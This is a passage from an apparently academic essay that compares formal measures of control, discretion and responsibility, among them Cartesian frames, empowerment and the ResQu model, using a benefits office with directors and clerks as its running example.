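For plans with several moves, the usual approach is to allow only uniform strategies. As Yazdanpanah and colleagues explain, a uniform strategy prescribes the same action in any two states that the agent can't tell apart. Suppose a clerk can see whether an application is late but not whether it has its documents. The clerk can then distinguish only two groups of applications, so only 2² = 4 of the 16 possible strategies are uniform. None of these grants every documented application and refuses every undocumented one, so without information about the documents, the clerk doesn't control whether the decisions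 match them. The clerk still controls whether the office grants the application on the desk, since "always grant" and "always refuse" are both uniform.

Requiring a uniform strategy is not enough to establish that Maisy can't open the safe. "Dial 448-961-5237 whatever the combination is" is a uniform strategy, and it opens the safe in the actual state. To rule it out, we must also require the strategy to succeed from every state that Maisy can't distinguish from the actual one. No strategy meets this requirement, because any sequence she dials fails for all the other combinations. Yazdanpanah and colleagues intend their definition of responsibility to reflect what agents know, but it tests strategies only from the actual state. Read literally, it would count Maisy as able to prevent the tragedy.

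An agent can also have the relevant knowledge without being reliable. Schwarz imagines Betsy, a novice who can barely hit the dartboard. A time traveller tells her that if she throws the next dart, she will hit the bullseye. On Schwarz's account, Betsy can now hit the bullseye even in the transparent sense, although she is no better at darts than before and would miss in most similar situations. Under effectivity, whether she has the ability depends on which possibilities count as replies. She lacks it if we let her aim vary as it usually does, but has it if we hold fixed what the time traveller knows.

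### The meteor problem

Requiring a guarantee against every reply can remove control altogether. In one of Garrabrant's examples, an agent sees whether it is raining and controls whether it carries an umbrella. Garrabrant then adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born. The agent now controls nothing, because the meteor world appears in every row. Any set of worlds the agent can ensure must include that world, and any set it can prevent must leave it out, so the agent cannot both ensure and prevent the same set.

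The agent can still ensure that it carries an umbrella unless there is a meteor. But it loses all control, however unlikely the meteor is. The same problem arises in the benefits office. If a fire could destroy the building before anyone decides, leaving the application undecided forever, the free clerk has no more control than the bound clerk, which is none.

An operation called Assume fixes this by deleting columns from the matrix. If we assume that no meteor strikes, the third column disappears and the agent regains control over the umbrella. We can then sensibly say that the free clerk controls the outcome on the assumption that the building survives. This is probably what most people mean when they call something "up to" a clerk.

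Assume can also delete columns that matter. Deleting the column in which the supervisor declines gives the clerk who needs a second signature control over the outcome. Similarly, the director regains control if the only column left is the one in which the free clerk follows the rule. When only one column remains, an agent controls every result that differs between two of the agent's rows. Control then requires only that the agent could have made a difference given what everyone else was actually going to do, which is much weaker than being able to guarantee the result whatever they do.

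One partial remedy is to ignore accidents but still consider every choice that another person could make. The free clerk then has control despite the risk of fire, while the director still does not. This is reasonable for questions about responsibility, where it matters whether a result was up to somebody else. But it means that the clerk's ability to depart from a rule counts against the director's control even if the clerk has never done so, while a fairly common accident does not count at all.

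Philosophers who analyse ability as a kind of possibility face a similar choice about what to hold fixed. David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer thought that the context of a conversation settles this choice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Jane can ride her bike if we consider only her constitution, but not if we also consider that someone has stolen the bike. The encyclopedia mentions the worry that what Jane is able to do should not depend on what other people are interested in. This worry matters less for a measure of control if its users state which columns they deleted.

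### Reliable success instead of a guarantee

Another response to the meteor is to require reliability instead of certainty. The encyclopedia describes Romy Jaster's "success view" of abilities, on which a person has the ability to do something if they do it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. A very unlikely meteor barely changes that proportion. Similarly, a good golfer who misses an easy putt keeps the ability to make such putts, and the hopeless darts player does not gain an ability from one lucky throw.

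In practice we often have to estimate reliability from a track record. Troquard proposes rules for keeping such a record, under which someone counts as able once evidence confirms the ability and until later evidence disconfirms it. In one version, bringing about a result confirms the ability, and a failed attempt disconfirms it. Applied to games of skill, this version would change a player's status too quickly. The darts player would count as able after one lucky hit until the next miss, and the golfer would count as unable after one missed putt. Troquard lets the system's designer choose what counts as evidence, so a more careful version could require several attempts.

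We can adapt Garrabrant's definitions by giving each column a probability. An agent can then reliably ensure S if some row leads to S with probability at least p, and can reliably prevent S if some row avoids S with probability at least p. The threshold p has to be above one half. A blind draw from a full pack gives a red card half the time, so with a threshold of one half you would count as able to draw a red card on request. Some agents with a single row would also count as controlling the toss of a fair coin. With a higher threshold, agents with a single row again control nothing, because the probabilities of S and not-S add up to one and can't both exceed one half.

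Unlike a guarantee, reliable control can belong to two people at once. Suppose that p is 90% and that the free clerk follows the director's rule 95% of the time, whichever rule it is. The clerk can still grant or refuse with certainty. The director can now secure either result with 95% probability by choosing a rule that requires it. Both therefore control the outcome, which is closer to how most people would describe an office with an obedient but free clerk. But the director's control depends on a prediction of what the clerk will do. The director could lose that control if the clerk became less willing to obey, even if the director's own choices stayed the same.

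An agent can also reliably control each case without reliably controlling all of them together. If the office receives 100 late, documented applications and the clerk decides each one independently, a rule that refuses them all leads to 100 refusals only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). The director therefore can't reliably ensure that all these applicants get the same answer.

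## Choosing a whole rule, and the discretion a rule leaves

A director who writes a rule decides what happens to every type of application at once, so the director's options are whole rules. The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of questions the office asks. At the benefits office, two yes-or-no questions, about the deadline and the documents, give four types of application and 2⁴ = 16 rules. If the office also asked whether the applicant had children, there would be eight types and 2⁸ = 256 rules. A fourth question would raise the number of rules to 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

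A free clerk who decides by type has the same sixteen rules to choose from, so counting rules does not distinguish the person who writes a rule from the person who applies it. Counting strategies does distinguish them, but not in a helpful way. A clerk who may also react to the director's rule could face 16 × 4 = 64 situations, one for each combination of rule and type, and so has 2⁶⁴ strategies, or about 18 billion billion. Nearly all of these differ only in what the clerk would do under rules the director did not choose, and once the director has picked a rule, the clerk again has only sixteen ways to decide by type.

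One difference between them is who acts last. If the software enforces the rule, nothing anyone does after the director affects the outcome, but if the clerk is free to decide, the applicant gets the clerk's decision.

A rule can respond only to the facts it mentions, but a clerk may also notice that the applicant was in hospital on the day of the deadline. Suppose 100 applications arrive, 25 of each type. The director's sixteen rules can produce only sixteen patterns of decisions. Clerks who decide each application separately can produce 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

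But the director's choice binds more people. A director with bound clerks can ensure that all 25 late, documented applicants get the same answer, which no single clerk could do if ten free clerks handled ten applications each.

Givati (2014), in *Game Theory and the Structure of Administrative Law*, compares the ways American agencies make policy along two similar dimensions. Timing is whether the agency decides before or after firms act, and breadth is whether it decides for everyone or tailors the policy to each firm. An agency that issues a rule decides early and broadly, and one that judges cases as they arise decides late and narrowly. But an agency can also decide early and narrowly, as the Food and Drug Administration does when it approves each new drug before anyone may sell it. So a benefits office could, in principle, have a director who decides first and still looks at every file.

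### Observing a case without seeing the file

It seems obvious that the clerk can observe whether an application is late and that a director who never opens a file can't. In Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, however, observing a fact means being able to make one's choice depend on it. An agent can observe S if, for any two of its choices a₀ and a₁, it also has a choice a that amounts to "if S, follow a₀, otherwise a₁". In every column e of the matrix, this choice must satisfy:

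- a·e = a₀·e if a·e is in S
- a·e = a₁·e if a·e is not in S

The agent's choices are closed under conditioning on S, meaning that combining two of them in this way always produces a choice the agent already has.

The next table applies this to a director with bound clerks. To keep it small, it ignores documents and considers one application.

| Director's rule | Application arrives on time | Application arrives late |
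|---|---|---|
| Grant all | On time, granted | Late, granted |
| Refuse all | On time, refused | Late, refused |
| Refuse late applications | On time, granted | Late, refused |
| Refuse on-time applications | On time, refused | Late, granted |

A director with all four rules can observe lateness, because combining the late entry from any row with the on-time entry from any other always gives a row of the table. For example, "if late, follow 'refuse all', otherwise follow 'grant all'" is the third row. A director with only the first two rows can't observe lateness, since that combination is missing. Neither director has looked at a date, but the one with four rules counts as observing lateness because somebody or something else in the office will check the date and act accordingly.

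The definition has the odd consequence that an agent with no choice can "observe" everything. If there is only one row, a₀ and a₁ are both that row, so it already satisfies the condition. The bound clerk can therefore observe everything. A director who may only grant everything can observe lateness, but loses this ability on gaining the option to refuse everything. Observability alone is therefore a bad measure of power, though it is useful for comparing directors who have more than one rule available.

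An agent can't both observe and control the same thing, where control means being able to ensure it and to prevent it. Suppose an agent controls S. Then in any given column, some row a₁ gives a result in S and some row a₀ gives a result outside it. To observe S, the agent would need a row that carries out "if S, follow a₀, otherwise a₁". If that row's result in this column were in S, it would have to match a₀'s result, which is outside S. If it were outside S, it would have to match a₁'s result, which is in S. Both are impossible, so no such row exists, and the agent can't observe S.

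This argument holds if the agent's choice affects whether S happens in even one column. A rule-writer's choice can do this because people react to rules. Some applicants may send their forms on time only if they know that the office refuses late ones. Whether they are late depends partly on the director's rule, so the director no longer counts as observing lateness. A clerk who picks up a form that has already arrived still counts as observing lateness, because the clerk can't change when it came. Here the formal definition agrees with common sense about who is in a position to see the case.

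### When a rule is an option at all

Counting sixteen rules as options assumes that whoever picks a rule will carry it out. Software can guarantee this for a director, but a free clerk who adopts a personal policy on Monday might not follow it on Friday.

Philosophers have argued about this mostly through the example of Professor Procrastinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original example to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978. Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) discusses a well-known variation. In the encyclopedia's version, a graduate student wants comments on a paper before giving it as a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees to review the paper and does so, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If Procrastinate declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and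 a second-rate offer. If Procrastinate agrees and then writes nothing, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate could agree and write the review but, after agreeing, would freely choose not to write it.

Possibilists think that Procrastinate ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action Procrastinate could follow. Actualists think that Procrastinate ought to decline, because agreeing would actually turn out worse than declining.

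The two sides can agree about what Procrastinate is able to do. PhilPapers' *actualism and possibilism in ethics* counts an act as something a person could do if an available schedule of intentions would lead to it. "Agree and write" passes this test because Procrastinate could intend to agree today and intend to write on Friday, and following that schedule would produce a review. Smith also considered a stricter test, on which you are now able to do something later only if you would do it if you wanted to now. "Agree and write" fails this test if nothing Procrastinate wants or intends today would make a difference on Friday.

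*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) emphasises that Jackson and Pargetter separated the question of which options to consider from the question of how to evaluate them. They were willing to count "agree and write" as an option, and evaluated each option by what would happen if the agent took it. Present-control accounts exclude that option because Procrastinate can't secure it now. One such account is Douglas Portmore's securitism, which *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2015) classifies as a form of actualism.

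| Account | Is "agree and write" an option today? | Should Procrastinate agree today? |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Yes | Yes |
| Jackson and Pargetter's actualism | Yes | No |
| Present control | No | No |

In the middle row, Procrastinate ought to decline and also ought to agree and then write, but can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) reports Jackson and Pargetter's reply that Procrastinate ought to decline only because agreeing would not lead to a review. If Procrastinate did agree and write one, this would no longer be true, and so there would have been no duty to decline. Procrastinate can therefore do everything that Procrastinate ought to do. The two duties still seem hard to use together as advice, since the student needs an answer today.

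Possibilism has a more serious problem when the stakes are high. If having no offers would drive the student to suicide, it sounds terrible to insist that Procrastinate ought to agree when we know that no review will follow. Possibilists can reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional duty to agree and write, and a conditional duty to decline given that the review won't get written. They can also say that a friend should advise Procrastinate to decline, even though the advice would be false. The philosopher Fred Feldman compared this to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what we say. If lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell the child to turn right.

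Critics usually complain that actualism lets people off too easily, because their own bad habits cancel their duties. Present-control accounts seem to face the same complaint.

### Future choices as rows or columns

Measured control depends on whether an agent's own later choices belong in the rows of the matrix or in the columns. If they belong in the rows, Procrastinate controls today whether the student gets a first-rate offer, because "agree and write" ensures it and "decline" prevents it. If Friday's choice belongs in the columns, Procrastinate can still prevent a first-rate offer but can't ensure one.

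The choice of test also changes how many rules a clerk has. Suppose a free clerk plans on Monday to grant late applications that have their documents, but will be tired by Friday and refuse every late application, whatever the clerk decides on Monday. On the more generous test, all sixteen rules are options on Monday. On the present-control test, the clerk can settle only what happens to the two on-time types, which leaves 2² = 4 rules.

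It seems better to put later choices in the columns, as long as we measure control again when each later choice arrives. The clerk is still responsible for what happens on Friday, because on Friday the clerk can grant the application just by deciding to, but the clerk had not already secured the grant on Monday. Putting later choices in the rows too would credit people with control over outcomes that none of their decisions could yet settle.

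A stricter view limits options to acts of will. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, adapts Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor choosing between three drugs. Drug A would relieve her patient's symptoms. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient and the other would kill him, but Jill doesn't know which is which. Given what she knows, she should give drug A. But suppose somebody has secretly replaced the contents of drug A's packaging. Jill can't give drug A, so it seems she ought to give whatever is in that packaging. Yet she might also have a seizure before she opens it, which suggests that her options are really things like trying or deciding to open it. Schwarz lists Brian Hedden among several philosophers who have defended this view on similar grounds.

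Taken strictly, this would mean that a rule is never an option for a director, who can only decide to issue one. Schwarz softens this by pointing out that we normally ignore far-fetched possibilities. If we ignore the chance that the software fails, "refuse late applications" is an option for a director with bound clerks. For a director with free clerks, it is an option only if we may ignore the chance that they disobey, and in most offices that chance isn't far-fetched.

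Schwarz also argues that a good description of an option must leave the agent certain which choice would amount to it. A clerk who can't reliably recognise fraud can therefore choose the rule "refuse applications that look fraudulent to me" but not the rule "refuse fraudulent applications", and the two will sometimes give different answers.

### Commitment as giving up one's own rows

In a Cartesian frame, an agent commits by deleting some of its own rows. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver with three routes. The seaside road is worth 1 to her in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun. The highway is worth 5 and the country road 6, whatever the weather. If she commits to avoiding the country road, she deletes that row, and the most she can guarantee herself falls from 6 to 5.

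A commitment like the driver's can be useful when it changes what somebody else will do, or what the agent will do later, even though deleting rows can't add to what an agent is able to ensure or prevent. Suppose Procrastinate could agree to help and make it impossible not to, perhaps by arranging to go through the paper with the student in a locked room. Friday's matrix then loses the row "don't write", and today's matrix gains a row that guarantees the student a first-rate offer. Procrastinate has given up control on Friday to gain it today, and possibilists, actualists and defenders of present control should all be happy with the arrangement.

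Government agencies have similar reasons to bind themselves. Givati describes a holdup problem in which a firm considers building a plant that uses a certain technology. Once the plant is built, the firm can't easily move it, so the Environmental Protection Agency may be tempted to rule the technology illegal. Firms that expect this will build in another country instead. The agency can avoid the problem by issuing a rule that permits the technology, giving up its option to be strict later.

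Givati's leniency problem is the reverse. A city may be reluctant to condemn a type of building once people are living in it, and builders who know this will build anyway. A rule that clearly prohibits such buildings in advance can deter the builders, but only if it removes the city's option to be lenient later. A director who announces a deadline but can quietly waive it has not removed any options, and applicants may work this out.

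Handing part of a choice to somebody else is a different operation, which Garrabrant and colleagues call externalizing. Considered as one agent, the whole office has sixteen rules. If it commits to refusing late applications, it keeps four rows, one for each way of treating the two on-time types. If it instead lets an outside body decide about late applications, it also keeps four rows, but it now faces four columns, one for each way the outside body might treat the two late types. The office then has to wait to learn how late applicants will be treated, whereas if it had committed, it would know that it will refuse them.

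### Measuring discretion in bits

A director who leaves gaps in a rule hands part of the choice to the clerks. Discretion is the set of choices a rule leaves open to whoever applies it, and a simple way to measure it is to count the complete rules that are still possible and take the logarithm to base 2:

discretion = log₂(number of complete rules still allowed)

Choice is measured in bits, where one bit is the amount of choice in a single yes-or-no decision. With no restrictions, the clerk has sixteen possible rules, or four bits. A binding rule that fixes the decision for three of the four types leaves two complete rules, or one bit.

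| What the binding rule requires | Complete rules left | Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 4 bits |
| Treat the two late types alike | 8 | 3 bits |
| Refuse late applications | 4 | 2 bits |
| Refuse late applications and grant on-time, documented ones | 2 | 1 bit |
| Refuse late applications and grant all others | 1 | 0 bits |

The second row shows why it helps to count complete rules instead of open types. A requirement to treat the two late types alike leaves both types open, but it removes half of the complete rules the clerk could choose.

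Bits of discretion measure what the rule permits, which may be less than what the clerk can do. A free clerk with the director's complete rule has no discretion, but can still ignore the rule and grant a late application. The bound clerk, whose software enforces the rule, can do exactly what the rule permits.

The measure also depends on whether the clerk may decide each application of an open type separately. If so, 25 applications give the clerk 25 bits of discretion. If the clerk must treat them all alike, they give one bit, however many arrive. Counting one bit per open type also ignores how common each type is, so a rule that leaves open a type covering 90% of applications scores the same as one that leaves open a type covering 1%. Weighting each type's bits by its share of applications corrects this, and the two rules then leave 0.9 and 0.01 bits per application.

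A harder problem comes from counting options without regard to how much they differ. A clerk who can award any whole number of pounds from nothing to £500 has 501 possible awards, or about 8.97 bits (log₂ 501), for a single type of case. That is more than twice as much as a clerk who can grant or refuse each of the four types, although most of the extra choices differ by only a few pounds. Bits are probably most informative when the actions are few and clearly different.

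### Discretion in statutes

Political scientists who study real laws can't list every complete rule that a statute allows, so they use rougher measures. In their 1999 book *Delegating Powers*, David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran studied 257 important American laws passed between 1947 and 1992. They worked out what share of each law's major provisions gave authority to the executive, which we can call r. They then checked the law for fourteen kinds of procedural constraint, such as reporting requirements, public hearings and time limits, and calculated the share of these that it contained, c. Their measure is:

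discretion = r × (1 − c)

Suppose the law governing the benefits office has four major provisions, one for each type of application, and only one of them lets officials decide, so r = 0.25. If the law also requires annual reports and public hearings, c = 2/14 and the office's discretion is about 0.21. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress tended to give the executive less discretion when the president came from the other party, as they expected on the theory that legislators delegate more readily to people who share their aims.

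The formula treats all provisions as equally important and all constraints as equally restrictive. A duty to publish an annual report lowers the score as much as letting legislators overturn the office's decisions. But the reporting duty leaves the clerk with the same two possible answers, and so the same one bit. The duty may still affect which answer the clerk gives, so the formula seems to mix the choices officials have with the pressures on how they use them.

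In their 2002 book *Deliberate Discretion?*, John Huber and Charles Shipan used a simpler measure, the length of the law. They reasoned that, among laws on the same subject, longer ones usually contain more detailed instructions and so leave officials less discretion. The laws they compared included American state laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and labour laws in parliamentary democracies. They found that legislators tended to write longer laws when they disagreed with the executive and had the capacity to write detailed policy.

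A law's length is easy to measure and lets researchers compare many legislatures, but it can be a very poor measure of the discretion a particular law leaves. "Refuse every application" is three words long and leaves no discretion, while a long paragraph inviting clerks to weigh an applicant's health, income, family and reasons for being late could leave the decision entirely to them. Comparing laws on one subject reduces this problem, though a law may also be longer because it gives officials more to do.

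## Measuring control by information and by options removed

Bits can measure what happens in an office as well as what its rules permit. Information theory provides ways to calculate how much one thing depends on another, including how much an outcome depends on a particular agent.

The first idea we need is entropy, which measures how uncertain you are about something before you find it out. If each result x has probability p(x), the entropy is:

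H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Half of the applications at the benefits office arrive late. Under the rule "refuse late applications", the office refuses half of all applications, and the decision on a randomly chosen one has an entropy of 1 bit. Under "refuse everything", the entropy is 0 bits because the decision is always the same. If the office refuses only late, undocumented applications, it refuses a quarter of the total, and the entropy is 0.81 bits.

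Conditional entropy, H(Z | Y), is how much uncertainty about Z remains on average once you know Y. Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty that knowing Y removes:

I(Y; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | Y)

If clerks follow the director's rule, knowing whether an application is late removes all uncertainty about the decision, so lateness and the decision share 1 bit of information. Knowing only whether the application has its documents removes no uncertainty, so documents and the decision share 0 bits.

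### Empowerment

Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's choices could carry into a later outcome. If A is the agent's action and S is the later state of the world, then:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

The maximum covers every way the agent might mix its actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) traces the measure to a 2005 proposal by Klyubin and colleagues.

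The formula uses a maximum because mutual information alone depends on the agent's habits. A free clerk who refuses every application is predictable, so the clerk's actions share no information with the outcomes. If the same clerk granted half of the applications at random, actions and outcomes would share 1 bit, the most possible with two outcomes. The free clerk therefore has 1 bit of empowerment per case, whatever the clerk usually does. The bound clerk has only one action and so has 0 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the random mixing is only meant to score a situation, not to predict how anyone will behave.

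*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) explains that when chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. A clerk who can only refuse by letter or by email has 0 bits of empowerment over whether the office refuses.

Empowerment is more useful when chance plays a part, because it can give partial scores, whereas a guarantee is all or nothing. Suppose a grant needs a second signature, and the supervisor signs half of the applications at random. The clerk's information is highest when the clerk signs 40% of the time. The office then grants 20% of applications, and its decisions have an entropy of 0.72 bits. The supervisor's unpredictability accounts for 0.40 bits of this, leaving 0.32 bits for the clerk. This puts the clerk between the bound clerk and the free clerk, which seems right. None of Bervoets's rankings gave this result. If the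 supervisor signed 90% of the time, the clerk would have 0.76 bits.

Unlikely accidents also matter less. With a 1% chance of a fire that leaves the application undecided, the free clerk still has 0.99 bits. Similarly, a director whose free clerks follow the rule 95% of the time, whichever rule it is, has 0.71 bits over a single application. The clerk who handles it still has 1 bit. We shouldn't add these two figures, because each comes from varying one person's choices while holding the other's behaviour fixed.

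### Many cases, and bits that nobody wants

With 100 applications, 25 of each of four types, a clerk who freely decides each one has 100 bits, and a director who chooses one of sixteen binding rules has 4. But each of the director's bits settles the result for 25 people, while each of the clerk's settles it for one, so the clerk doesn't seem to have 25 times as much control over what happens to applicants.

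Both totals depend on how finely we describe the outcome. If we record only the number of grants, the clerk can produce 101 different counts (6.66 bits) and the director only five (2.32 bits). *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of description explicit by adding a "sensor", which picks out the parts of the future that the agent wants to control. For continuous quantities, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) warns that empowerment can become infinite if there is no noise and measurement precision is unlimited.

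The amount of control also depends on how many steps are counted. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) also defines the measure for a sequence of actions. For example, a clerk's screen may offer only "refuse" today, but the clerk could order a paper form and grant the application tomorrow. The clerk's control is then 0 bits measured over one step and 1 bit measured over two.

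A more basic problem is that the choices counted in bits may be of no use to the person who has them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a robot that can offer a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first has seven switches, none of which affects anything the person might want. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives eight choices per step and 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits over the three steps. The second interface lets the person achieve any one of four goals at the first, second or third step, or achieve none. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possibilities, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore offer the switches.

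The benefits office could have the same problem. If the bound clerk may print each refusal letter in any of sixteen typefaces, the clerk has 4 bits per letter, as many as the director has over the whole office.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure that Heitzig and Potham based on goals. For each goal g that a person might have, let C(g) be the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. The measure is:

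power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham require the exponent ζ to be above 1, so that one reliable ability counts for more than several unreliable ones. Suppose ζ is 2 and the possible goals are a grant and a refusal. The free clerk then has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, the bound clerk has log₂(0 + 1) = 0 bits, and the clerk whose supervisor signs half the time has log₂(0.25 + 1) = 0.32 bits. The choice of typeface adds nothing because it is not among the goals. But if whoever lists the goals leaves off "grant a fraudulent application", the measure will miss a choice that a clerk could deserve blame for.

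If someone secretly swaps the labels on the free clerk's buttons, the clerk still has 1 bit of empowerment, because each button still leads to a different result. But the clerk now fails at every goal, so power falls to minus infinity. *Active Inference* (2026) calculates "objective" empowerment from how the world works and "subjective" empowerment from the agent's beliefs about it. Comparing the two would not reveal the swap, because the clerk has 1 bit of each. It would reveal that Maisy doesn't know the combination of the safe, because she has 1 bit of objective empowerment over whether it opens but almost no subjective empowerment.

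*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that empowerment does not account for bounded rationality or for whether people achieve their goals, and gives no way to combine the scores of several people. The clerk's 100 bits illustrate the problem of bounded rationality, since nobody could consider 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of decisions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies assistants that increase one person's empowerment while reducing a bystander's. If the benefits office dropped the second signature, the clerk's empowerment would rise to 1 bit, and that of a supervisor who used to have the last word would fall to 0.

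### How much a person adds to an automated decision

Empowerment measures what an agent could do to an outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, instead measured what a person adds to the output of a partly automated system. Their formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation's variables) / H(Z)

Z is the action the whole system carries out. The automation's variables are the data it collected, its analysis of them and the action it selected. The numerator is the uncertainty about Z that remains once we know all these variables, and Douer and Meyer attribute that uncertainty to the human. A score of 0 means the automation's variables completely determine Z, and a score of 1 means Z is independent of them.

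We can apply the measure to the benefits office by treating the verdict of the director's rule as the automation. If a clerk overrides a random 10% of verdicts, knowing the verdict leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the decision. The decisions overall have an entropy of 1 bit, so the clerk scores 0.47. The next table gives the scores of six clerks under "refuse late applications".

| Clerk | Empowerment per case | ResQu score |
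|---|---|---|
| Bound clerk | 0 bits | 0 |
| Free clerk who always follows the rule | 1 bit | 0 |
| Free clerk who overrides a random 10% of verdicts | 1 bit | 0.47 |
| Free clerk who grants late applications if they have documents | 1 bit | 0.62 |
| Free clerk who ignores the rule and flips a coin | 1 bit | 1 |
| Free clerk who always does the opposite of the rule | 1 bit | 0 |

An obedient free clerk scores the same as the bound clerk, because ResQu measures how far the clerk departed from the rule, not how far the clerk could have. It also gives high scores for noise. The clerk who flips a coin gets the maximum, while the clerk who carefully replaces the director's rule with a kinder one gets 0.62. That score assumes that the software doesn't record which applications have documents. If it does, the clerk's decisions can be predicted completely from its data and the score falls to 0. The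 defiant clerk, who reverses every decision, scores 0 for the same reason.

The director's contribution is even harder to detect in these data. If the same rule has been in force for years, the director's choice of rule has no entropy, so it can't share information with anything. If that rule is "refuse everything" and the clerks obey it, the formula is undefined because it becomes 0 divided by 0. To detect the director's contribution, we need data from periods with different rules. Suppose the office spends half its time under "refuse late applications" and half under "refuse undocumented applications", and the clerks obey both. The two rules disagree about two of the four types of application, so someone who knows an application's type but not the current rule has an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the decision. The director's choice of rule therefore scores 0.5. If the director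 had kept to one rule, the choice would have scored 0, even though that rule would have decided just as many applications.

Douer and Meyer applied their model to a weapon system that identifies possible targets and that an operator can always overrule. They calculated that a rational operator would score below 20% if the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. The score was the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only stop it. They conclude that putting a human in the loop does not ensure that the human has a meaningful role. This seems right about who will influence the results, but an operator who could have stopped a wrongful attack and let it happen would still be an obvious person to hold responsible.

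### Testing the measure in the laboratory

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory inspectors, accepting or rejecting items shown as rectangles on a screen. Defective items, 40% of the total, tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A classifier also judged each item and displayed a red or green square. Participants could follow or ignore the classifier, and they earned points for correct decisions and lost points for wrong ones.

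In the first experiment, 60 students each completed 100 trials with each of two classifiers, one right 69% of the time and the other right 87% of the time. For half of the students, the lengths of good and defective items overlapped a lot, which made the students' own judgement less accurate. In the second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with two classifiers that were equally good at telling good items from defective ones. One classifier weighted missed defects and false alarms the same way the students' points did. The other flagged items much more readily, so it missed almost no defective items but flagged 65% of the good ones.

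The predicted score assumes a perfectly rational inspector. Douer and Meyer calculated the measured score from what participants did. Participants also rated how much they had relied on the classifier and how well they could have managed without it, and these ratings gave a felt score from 1 to 7.

| Participant's own judgement | Classifier | Predicted | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
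| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The correlation was 0.98 between the predicted and measured averages, and 0.943 between the measured and felt averages. The model therefore predicted very well which conditions would produce higher scores. It was much worse at predicting the scores themselves when a less accurate participant had an accurate classifier. In that case it predicted 12%, but the results were 46% and 43%.

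Douer and Meyer attribute this gap to participants' overconfidence. Participants would have made better decisions by always following the classifier, which would have given them a score of 0. Much of their measured "responsibility" therefore came from overruling a classifier whose judgments were better than theirs, so the problem with noise affects real people as well as hypothetical clerks who flip coins.

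The felt score is also closer to a feeling of having contributed than to one of being answerable. Participants answered a separate question about whether a human using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, less accurate participants gave this an average of 4.3 out of 7 even for the accurate classifier, where the model predicted a contribution of only 12%. The average for the less accurate classifier was 5.9. Participants apparently thought a good classifier reduced the user's responsibility but didn't remove it.

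### Judging a single past decision

ResQu uses entropy, which is defined over a distribution, so it can't score a single refusal. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) kept the original formula for repeated decisions and added two measures for a single event. The first is the share of the information behind the decision that came from the human, and the second is how reasonable the human's action was, given everything the human knew. If the system carried out the action without the human, they set the human's contribution to zero.

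In Douer and Meyer's example, an alert system reports a signal, but the human sees strong evidence against one and rejects the alert. The system turns out to be right, and the penalty for the mistake is 20 points. The probability of a signal was 72% given the system's report alone, 1% given the human's evidence alone, and 8% given both. The combined figure is much closer to the human's, and their formula, which uses a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, gives the human a share of 79%.

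The measure of reasonableness compares the expected value of the chosen action, U(chosen), with that of the best action available, U(best):

reasonableness = e^U(chosen) / e^U(best)

Rejecting the alert had an expected value of 7.6 points, and accepting it had one of −8.4. Rejecting was the best action and scores 1, despite how it turned out. Accepting scores almost 0.

This measure does separate the bound clerk from the obedient free clerk. Suppose both think granting the late, documented application would be worth 2 points more than refusing it. The free clerk who refuses scores e⁻² ≈ 0.14, while the bound clerk scores 1 because refusing was the best available action. However, the scores depend on the units used for the payoffs. If Douer and Meyer had divided all the payoffs in their example by ten, accepting the alert would have scored 0.20 instead of almost 0, even though the decision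 would have been the same.

### Feasible action-space reduction

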